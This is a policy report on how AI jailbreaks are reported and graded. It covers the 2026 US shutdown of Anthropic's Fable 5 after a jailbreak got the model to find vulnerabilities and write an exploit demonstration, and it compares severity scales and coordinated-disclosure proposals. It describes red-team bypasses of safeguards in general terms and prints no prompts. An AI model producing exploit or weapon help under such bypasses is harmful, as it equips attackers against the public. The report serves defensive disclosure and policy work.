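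The main worry is that the Chinese state may use the reports to mount attacks. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reporting system for the Atlantic Council in 2023 and found that reports reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to a rise in Chinese attackers' use of previously unknown flaws. Neither finding proves that a particular report was used in a particular attack, but a state that learns of flaws within 48 hours, when vendors have barely begun to fix them, has a clear opportunity to exploit them.

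The European Union's rule is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

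The EU rule covers only flaws that an attacker already knows about, so telling a government reveals less than it does under the Chinese rule. Even so, dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that the reports would give many governments a list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and thieves could steal. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report when wider circulation would create a security risk. This reduces the danger of a leak but does not stop the first government that receives a report from using the flaw.

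## The Fable 5 shutdown and the attempt to grade jailbreaks

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, the United States had no procedure for jailbreaks comparable to these rules for software flaws. Officials had to improvise one before the end of that week.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released them on the same day, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore all that kept the public from using the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on these safeguards before the release, by Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private firms. The testers found some jailbreaks, but no universal one.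 According to CNAS, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days.

### From release to shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers set off the crisis. While testing the newly released Fable 5, the researchers found a jailbreak that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack, and they promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model.

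Anthropic therefore had the report for at most two days before the government heard of it. Project Zero allows seven days even for flaws under attack. But nobody had agreed on a deadline for jailbreaks, and Amazon had at least gone to Anthropic first.

The White House asked the NSA to review the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday 12 June, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

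At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered both models and every foreign national, wherever they lived. It included foreigners in the United States because US export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. A French student in Ohio would have needed a licence, and so would Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

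The government seems to have wanted the models offline. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order had neither gone through an interagency review nor needed one. Several agencies took part informally. Still, one department could order restrictions that took a widely used model away from all its customers, while a dispute over one flaw in an office router can go before a board of ten agencies with written criteria.

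### Restoration

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about what they saw as a significant new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, presumably because the government could identify everyone who would use it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, as DW reported. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly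 three weeks after the shutdown.

### The government's account

The administration made its case mostly through unnamed officials. The fullest public statement came on 13 June from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In a post summarised by Tom's Hardware, he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

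*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports a different condition from an official, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could meet Sacks's condition by training a better classifier, but it could not harden the government's systems.

Officials may also have had motives unrelated to Amazon's finding. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. They also describe Anthropic's earlier feud with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The jailbreak may have prompted the order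 without being the main reason for it, so the episode is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a similar report about a company it trusted.

The government offered the public very little evidence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. A White House official said they felt they had "proof" after consulting the NSA. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", and referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Neither statement came with test results that an outsider could check.

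### Anthropic's account and its comparison tests

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already publicly known, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled models on such grounds, no developer could release a new one.

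More detail came on 30 June in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The first statement had not mentioned that demonstration. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same:

| Task in the Amazon report | Weaker models that Anthropic says could do it |
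|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Produce the one exploit demonstration | All eight tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The list includes models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models. If the tests are sound, a cheaper model could have given an attacker everything that Amazon got from Fable 5.

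Anthropic ran these tests itself and announced which models succeeded, but not how often. The choice of code also limits what the tests can show. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the unpublished Amazon paper, which Anthropic had sent her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Weaker models can match Fable 5 on easy flaws even if Fable 5 is far ahead on hard ones. To learn whether the jailbreak released the model's exceptional skills, a tester would have to try it on code with flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such skills, and the NSA apparently thought the safeguards could be removed, but neither published such a test.

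Moussouris denied that the behaviour was a bypass. She said the researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing patches, which is everyday work for defenders. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about the model's ability to write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Both descriptions could fit the same scripts, because a test that confirms a patch works often has to trigger the flaw on the unpatched version. Moussouris gives the best independent account of the paper, but she was also campaigning against the order and had signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it.

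Anthropic accepted that the Amazon technique had got past a safeguard. In Anthropic's view, though, the technique only unblocked requests in the "safety margin", its term for the mostly innocent requests that Fable 5's cautious settings block. This fits the search for flaws that other models can find, which Anthropic classes as low-risk. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic lists developing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to block. The demonstration may be harmless, since eight weaker models can reproduce it, but the classifiers are meant to prevent that kind of result.

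CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic added a classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had told Anthropic that its first changes were not good enough, and that it had to make more. Both accounts could be accurate, since safeguards can be strong against most attacks and still fail to block one known technique. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests.

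Officials were mainly concerned that someone had bypassed the safeguards, while Anthropic emphasized that the model had produced nothing dangerous. They had no agreed way to weigh these two facts together when judging how serious the jailbreak was.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale as a remedy. It outlined the idea on 30 June and published an early draft, prepared with its Glasswing partners, in the first days of July. It also invited people to report Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bug bounty company HackerOne. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

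An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners, public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output equals an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
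| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort lies between knowing the technique and running an attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

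Capability gain is about knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about knowledge of language models. A jailbreak that needs a very skilled prompter but produces work that impresses a professional hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If the model lists a hundred suspected flaws and three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three.

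The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the examples at either end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

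Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three grounds for raising it, without ruling out others. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may have no way to block the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may become more serious when combined with other unfixed findings. The draft does not explain how these grounds fit with the rule that scoring stops at zero, which matters for a jailbreak that has no measurable gain today but also has no fix.

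On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak that a trusted finder reports in confidence scores zero, while the same jailbreak posted on a forum gets the maximum score. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity rating, which reflects the real danger. But if developers fix the most severe jailbreaks first, a finder who keeps quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who publishes.

### How Log4Shell changes level

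Capability gain depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's level can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a logging-tool flaw that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. It scores this jailbreak at different dates.

Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak scores highly because it would give attackers access to a serious hole in software used around the world. In the third version, set in the present, the model produces the same answer, but Log4Shell is widely known and scanners detect it. The jailbreak therefore adds no capability, and its rating drops to CJS-0.

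The baseline has moved again since July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. The model can build complete exploits without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. A jailbreak that made Fable 5 build exploits of similar quality would have been a large capability gain in July, but would be a much smaller one now.

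This is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, because blocking help on Fable 5 protects few people if attackers can get the same help from GLM-5.3. But the score then falls because the world has become more dangerous, and a reader who sees only the number could easily take it for good news. The method also lets the company with the weakest safeguards set the standard for the rest, since each new model released without effective protection makes jailbreaks of better-protected models look less serious.

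### Scoring the Amazon report

The following scores for the Amazon jailbreak are an illustration, and not a rating by Anthropic or the government.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak's capability gain is zero because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks would be rated CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale.

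If an assessor doubts that evidence because the test used easy flaws, and gives the jailbreak a small capability gain, the other axes also count towards the score. Breadth is above zero because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities, though it enabled only one kind of work. Moussouris describes several manual steps, which suggests a low or middling score for ease of weaponisation. Discoverability is harder to judge. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a score of zero, but its researchers found it within days of the release. If other people could find it just as quickly, the score should be high. The total would probably fall in the lower or middle part of the scale.

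A critical rating would require the technique to give attackers much of what Mythos 5 can do, across many kinds of attack. The NSA may have believed that it did, but the published evidence does not show this.

If the scale had existed in June, it would have narrowed the argument without settling it, because almost everything depends on the first axis. The remaining question, which both sides could have tested, would have been what this technique could get from Fable 5 that nobody could get elsewhere. CAISI could have run that comparison in a few days on code it chose, but the order came one day after Jassy's call.

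### Another set of axes

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. Under the CNAS proposal, government agencies would judge a jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth but also covers fields other than hacking. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, and across several fields. Unlocks rates how dangerous the released material is, with a low rating for material that people can already get elsewhere, so it measures much the same thing as capability gain. Diffusion is close to discoverability but also considers how many people have the skill to reproduce the technique. Publishing a description of a technique spreads it less than publishing a prompt that anyone can paste.

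Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the CJS draft, measures whether a jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task in which the model acts by itself. This matters because a cyberattack using AI would probably involve many steps. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 went from single exchanges to long tasks within days. That is a clear increase in severity on the CNAS axes, but it would show up only indirectly on Anthropic's, perhaps as a gain in breadth or ease of weaponisation.

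CNAS offers no numbers, weights or rule for combining its four axes, so two agencies could agree on every axis and still disagree about how to respond. Anthropic's draft is more exact, but it has a mechanical rule that can produce CJS-0 before anyone has considered the other factors. A combined version might take depth from CNAS and scoring from Anthropic.

### Lessons from software scoring

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The current version, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has four groups of measures. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and across organisations. Other groups cover factors that change, such as the level of threat and the environment where an organisation runs the software.

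The two scales differ most in whether any part of the score stays constant over time. Log4Shell's Base score stays the same even though scanners can now detect it, because an unpatched server is as vulnerable today as it was in 2021. The CJS draft has no constant part, so its scores need a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without them, a CJS-2 from July and a CJS-2 from December may describe very different jailbreaks.

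Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against copying the way people have used CVSS. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by the severity score alone, which does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. Research cited in the article found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity score was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that considers factors such as exploitation and exposure. The CJS draft does not distinguish between a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers, although these are very different events.

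The draft includes some of the circumstances that a CVSS Base score omits, such as whether the technique is already public. But a government that automatically restricted models when a jailbreak was rated above a certain CJS level would repeat the mistake made with CVSS, and the consequences would be much larger than those of patching software in the wrong order.

### Objections to the scale

Developers would be grading their own products. Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a rival scoring project, argues that a framework run by the companies it evaluates will struggle for credibility. The experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, gives this some support. Its leader, Adam Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when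 to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. In the Fable 5 case, the developer that stood to lose most from a high score also chose the models for comparison and reported the results.

Self-grading is also common for software, and the National Vulnerability Database adds its own severity score. Finders have an interest in the rating too, since a higher one can bring them more money or attention. The draft's ban on lowering a provisional level gives little protection, because a developer that wants a low result can get it by scoring capability gain at zero. Developers could provide a better check by publishing the models they compared, the number of attempts and, where it is safe, the tasks, so that other people could repeat the comparison. Anthropic has taken a first step by publishing the names of the models.

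Another worry is that the scale undervalues help to beginners. It gives the highest capability gain rating to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed experts up. But most people who might misuse a chatbot are not expert hackers, and a jailbreak that taught a professional nothing could still let thousands of amateurs attempt attacks that were previously beyond them. The ease of weaponisation rating does not fill this gap, because it measures skill with language models rather than hacking. Mitchell notes, however, that the framework also counts a jailbreak as severe if it greatly reduces the skill, time or resources that a harmful task needs.

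The reply is that beginners can already get this help elsewhere. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration. But Jenkins is a professional, and a beginner may not be able to use the same tool, even if it is available to everyone. Researchers could test this by giving beginners the same task with existing tools and with the jailbroken model, and comparing how many succeed. Until somebody does, a score of zero for capability gain should mean that beginners gain nothing, not just that experts are unimpressed. A zero on this axis stops the scoring, so a mistaken zero would keep every other axis from counting.

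The scale also covers only cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak that got a model to help with biological weapons as well as hacking would get a CJS level for the hacking alone. CNAS's universality axis would reflect the jailbreak's wider scope, and so would the 0–10 score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which covers several subjects. That score gives 40 per cent of the weight to the share of tested developers and models that the jailbreak affects, so a jailbreak that worked on every model tested would score at least four out of ten, whatever it produced. The rest of the score depends on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is.

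Extending Anthropic's approach to biology would be difficult. A tester can run exploit code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody should test instructions for a pathogen by following them. Assessments of capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion, and the comparison with existing sources would be harder to check. This is a good reason to begin with cyberattacks, though governments will still need some way to judge other kinds of jailbreaks.

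### An industry version

By November the work had moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared system would make it harder for one company to choose a scale that makes its own models look safer, and would let a finder who reports the same jailbreak to several developers describe it to each in the same terms. But the system would grade jailbreaks of the forum members' own models, so an outside body would have to do at least some of the scoring before a government could rely on it.

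## The case for coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only after someone reports the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers could report theirs directly to Anthropic because the two companies already worked together. Most people who find jailbreaks have no such connection. Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that these outsiders catch jailbreaks that developers miss, and that the public is safer if outsiders can report their findings privately, get an answer and eventually publish.

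Developers do miss jailbreaks. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in its new model GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. AISI is a government institute with expert staff, so this doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. But Gleave cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Cohen and Sherrets argue in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and notice problems that people close to a system overlook.

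### Finders with nowhere to go

Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, found in their August 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but finders must be accepted into the programmes and are bound by non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. A user of Google's chatbot can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain the technique behind it.

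Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. With no formal channel for reporting jailbreaks, he wrote to the address the company gives for safety problems. He says he included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether the jailbreak still works, and so can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

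Some people who find jailbreaks post their methods on social media, which led Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, to call the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Others tell only one developer, or nobody, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. Finders might also sell their jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that a black market could develop if finders have no legitimate, well-paid way to report.

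Nobody has counted how many jailbreaks finders report privately and how many they publish, and a finder who wants attention might publish even if a good reporting channel existed. The argument only requires that some finders would rather report. Barton-Cooper's email is one example, and so are the researchers who came to Longpre with flaws affecting several developers and asked where to send them.

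### Judging a report against the developer's promises

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* (Cattell et al., 2024) proposes a process mainly for settling whether a report describes a real flaw. The process replaces the CVE programme's single definition of a vulnerability with a standard for each system, which the developer publishes in a model card, a document describing the model. There the developer states the system's intent, meaning its purpose and how well it should perform, and its scope, which includes known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

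A finder submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced, and argues that they contradict the model card. The developer checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour breaks a promise. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the finder can't see. Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, the system keeps the samples and retests them from time to time, because a flaw fixed in one version of a model can return in the next.

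If the mathematics tutor is supposed to give hints without finished answers, according to its model card, then the pupil's phrase for getting a finished answer exposes a flaw, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. The developer could reply that the tutor gives away one answer in ten thousand and that the pupil picked that one. Cattell and colleagues allow this defence because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, but they accept that some outputs are intolerable even once. Accurate instructions for a weapon would presumably be among them.

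The weakness is that developers write their own cards, so a developer could avoid most jailbreak reports by promising very little. One of the paper's sample statements describes a language model with no protections and puts a whole class of attacks out of scope. The proposal would extend a card to cover common uses the developer had not planned for, but it is unclear whether that would override an explicit disclaimer. Still, a company that wants to sell its model as safe would find such a disclaimer embarrassing.

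The organisers tested the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, with model cards, a platform for reports and an independent panel for disputes. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that the approach was feasible, though one of them, Avijit Ghosh, had co-written the original proposal. The developer involved had also agreed to take part, so the event gives little evidence of how a company would treat reports it didn't want.

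### A shared report and a coordination centre

When one developer takes a jailbreak report seriously, that does not help other developers whose models have the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, March 2025) proposed a way to reach all of them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises that paper's aims as better protection for outside researchers, a standard for reports, and infrastructure for coordination.

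According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the standard report borrows from software security and comes with rules that require finders to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly. In return, developers would promise not to punish finders who followed the rules. A coordination centre would collect flaw reports, analyse them and share them with the organisations affected. The paper also urges governments buying AI systems to prioritise those that outsiders have evaluated, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

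British officials supported the general idea later that year but were more cautious. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, applies the lessons of software disclosure to jailbreaks, which it calls safeguard bypasses. It covers programmes that pay for reports and those that only accept them. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, notes that it draws on AISI's experience as a judge in a public contest to attack AI agents.

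The two agencies want developers to have mature security management before they invite reports, because developers without it may mishandle them. A developer should first look for weaknesses itself and address any it finds. It should then tell participants exactly what counts as success, and give each report a unique identifier so that staff can track and reproduce it. The agencies warned that sorting reports could be expensive and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they left open how to judge severity, how public such programmes should be, and how developers could cooperate when a jailbreak works on several models.

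### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which launched on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of the coordination system. Its designers first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

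On FLARE-AI, the finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site does not accept the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, since even possessing such evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the finder completes six required fields and can add more, up to about 30 in all.

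Suppose a pharmacist called Hana finds that a certain way of asking gets a chatbot from a company called Alder to answer questions about poisons that it should refuse. The same technique works on a chatbot from another company, Birch. Her report might look like this:

| Part of the report | What Hana enters |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An identifier, with contact details if she wishes |
| System | Alder's and Birch's chatbots, with the versions she used |
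| Classification | No known harm yet, but open to misuse |
| Description | Which kinds of request the technique unblocks |
| Impact | Possible physical harm to people |
| Time | When she found it |
| Optional details | Steps to reproduce it, how often it works, screenshots, session identifiers that help developers find their logs, the policy it violates, and whether she has published it or plans to |

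The finder's plans for publication matter because a developer has to react much faster if a jailbreak is about to appear on social media. Yet Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC and Google asked about those plans.

Hana can download the finished report and send it herself, in which case the site keeps no copy. She can also choose recipients from a list, where the organisations most likely to be affected are already selected. The list includes CERT/CC, which receives reports through its VINCE platform. Experts there and on a related team for AI security incidents review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number and a public note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC has already published one notice about jailbreaks.

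FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But at launch the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, though the designers plan to connect the remaining recipients. Zhu and colleagues gave no figures for its use, and they left for future research whether the form leads people to report more flaws or helps developers fix them sooner. FLARE-AI is therefore good evidence that a common form is possible, but not yet that finders will use it or that developers will respond.

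### One report through a clearinghouse

FLARE-AI can deliver Hana's report, but the recipients still have to check it, grade it and agree on a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do this work.

Hana submits her report, and the clearinghouse verifies who she is. She signs an agreement to keep the full prompt and the harmful answers secret. Unlike the agreements in existing bounty programmes, it lets her describe her work in general terms later.

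Staff then reproduce the jailbreak and grade it on a scale that all the leading developers helped write. They ask an outside toxicologist whether the answers are accurate, because confident but wrong answers about poisons show that a safeguard failed but give a poisoner little help. Alder cannot lower the grade on its own.

Next, the clearinghouse notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Hana tested only two chatbots, so someone must check the others. If the staff do this and find that a third company, Cedar, is also affected, Cedar hears about the jailbreak on the same day as Alder, even though Hana never used its product. The proposal does not specify which governments to notify, a question that caused trouble with Meltdown and Spectre.

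The notice starts an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a "reasonable time to fix" but give no number of days. They mention that older software embargoes lasted a few months. CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90 are obvious models. During the embargo, Alder uses Hana's prompt and variations on it to train a classifier. The clearinghouse hosts the examples securely so that Birch and Cedar can train theirs without starting from nothing. The proposal assumes that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, at least enough to block the reported technique.

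Alder and Birch finish in time, but Cedar does not. When the embargo ends, Hana publishes a general account and receives credit and a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse adds the case to its public statistics on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take.

Publishing a general account is better than permanent silence or full publication, and it solves much of the problem with applying software deadlines to jailbreaks. Releasing the full prompt while Cedar is still vulnerable would be reckless, but Hana can put pressure on Cedar without it by revealing that Cedar missed the deadline. A skilled attacker might still learn from her account that Cedar is worth attacking, but would have to rediscover the technique.

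Developers could adopt much of this without waiting for a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish their grading criteria, let independent experts hear appeals, accept reports all year and share data on jailbreaks with one another. Anthropic already comes close to this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and is limited to cyber jailbreaks, but it shows that a developer can accept these terms.

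### Legal risks for finders

To show that a chatbot's safeguards fail, Hana has to ask it for harmful answers, and those requests violate developers' usage policies. Cohen and Sherrets add that terms forbidding "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter researchers if companies read them broadly. A company could close Hana's account, which would end her research on that model, or threaten to sue.

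A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to do either to someone who tests in good faith. Software companies often make such promises, but they usually cover only the kinds of flaw their disclosure programmes accept. If a company's programme excludes jailbreaks, Hana may not be protected, even if the company welcomes reports about its website. Alder's promise also doesn't bind Birch, so she needs protection from both companies to find out whether her jailbreak works on both chatbots.

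Developers also cannot promise researchers that prosecutors won't charge them. HackerOne has urged the US Justice Department to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research. A developer's permission would be no defence in cases involving child sexual abuse material, so FLARE-AI does not accept reports of it.

American copyright law adds some uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years, and an existing one covers good-faith security research. HackerOne supported another for AI research, but the office declined to recommend it in 2024, largely because it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban on breaking locks. Comments on petitions to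 renew the current exemptions were due on 28 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. Renewal would not extend them to jailbreaks, and even a new exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. A clear safe harbour from each developer would therefore help most people who find jailbreaks more than a new exemption would.

### Legal risks for developers

Developers may have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered. If somebody later uses Hana's jailbreak to poison a neighbour, the victim's family could sue Alder and use her report to show that the company knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks.

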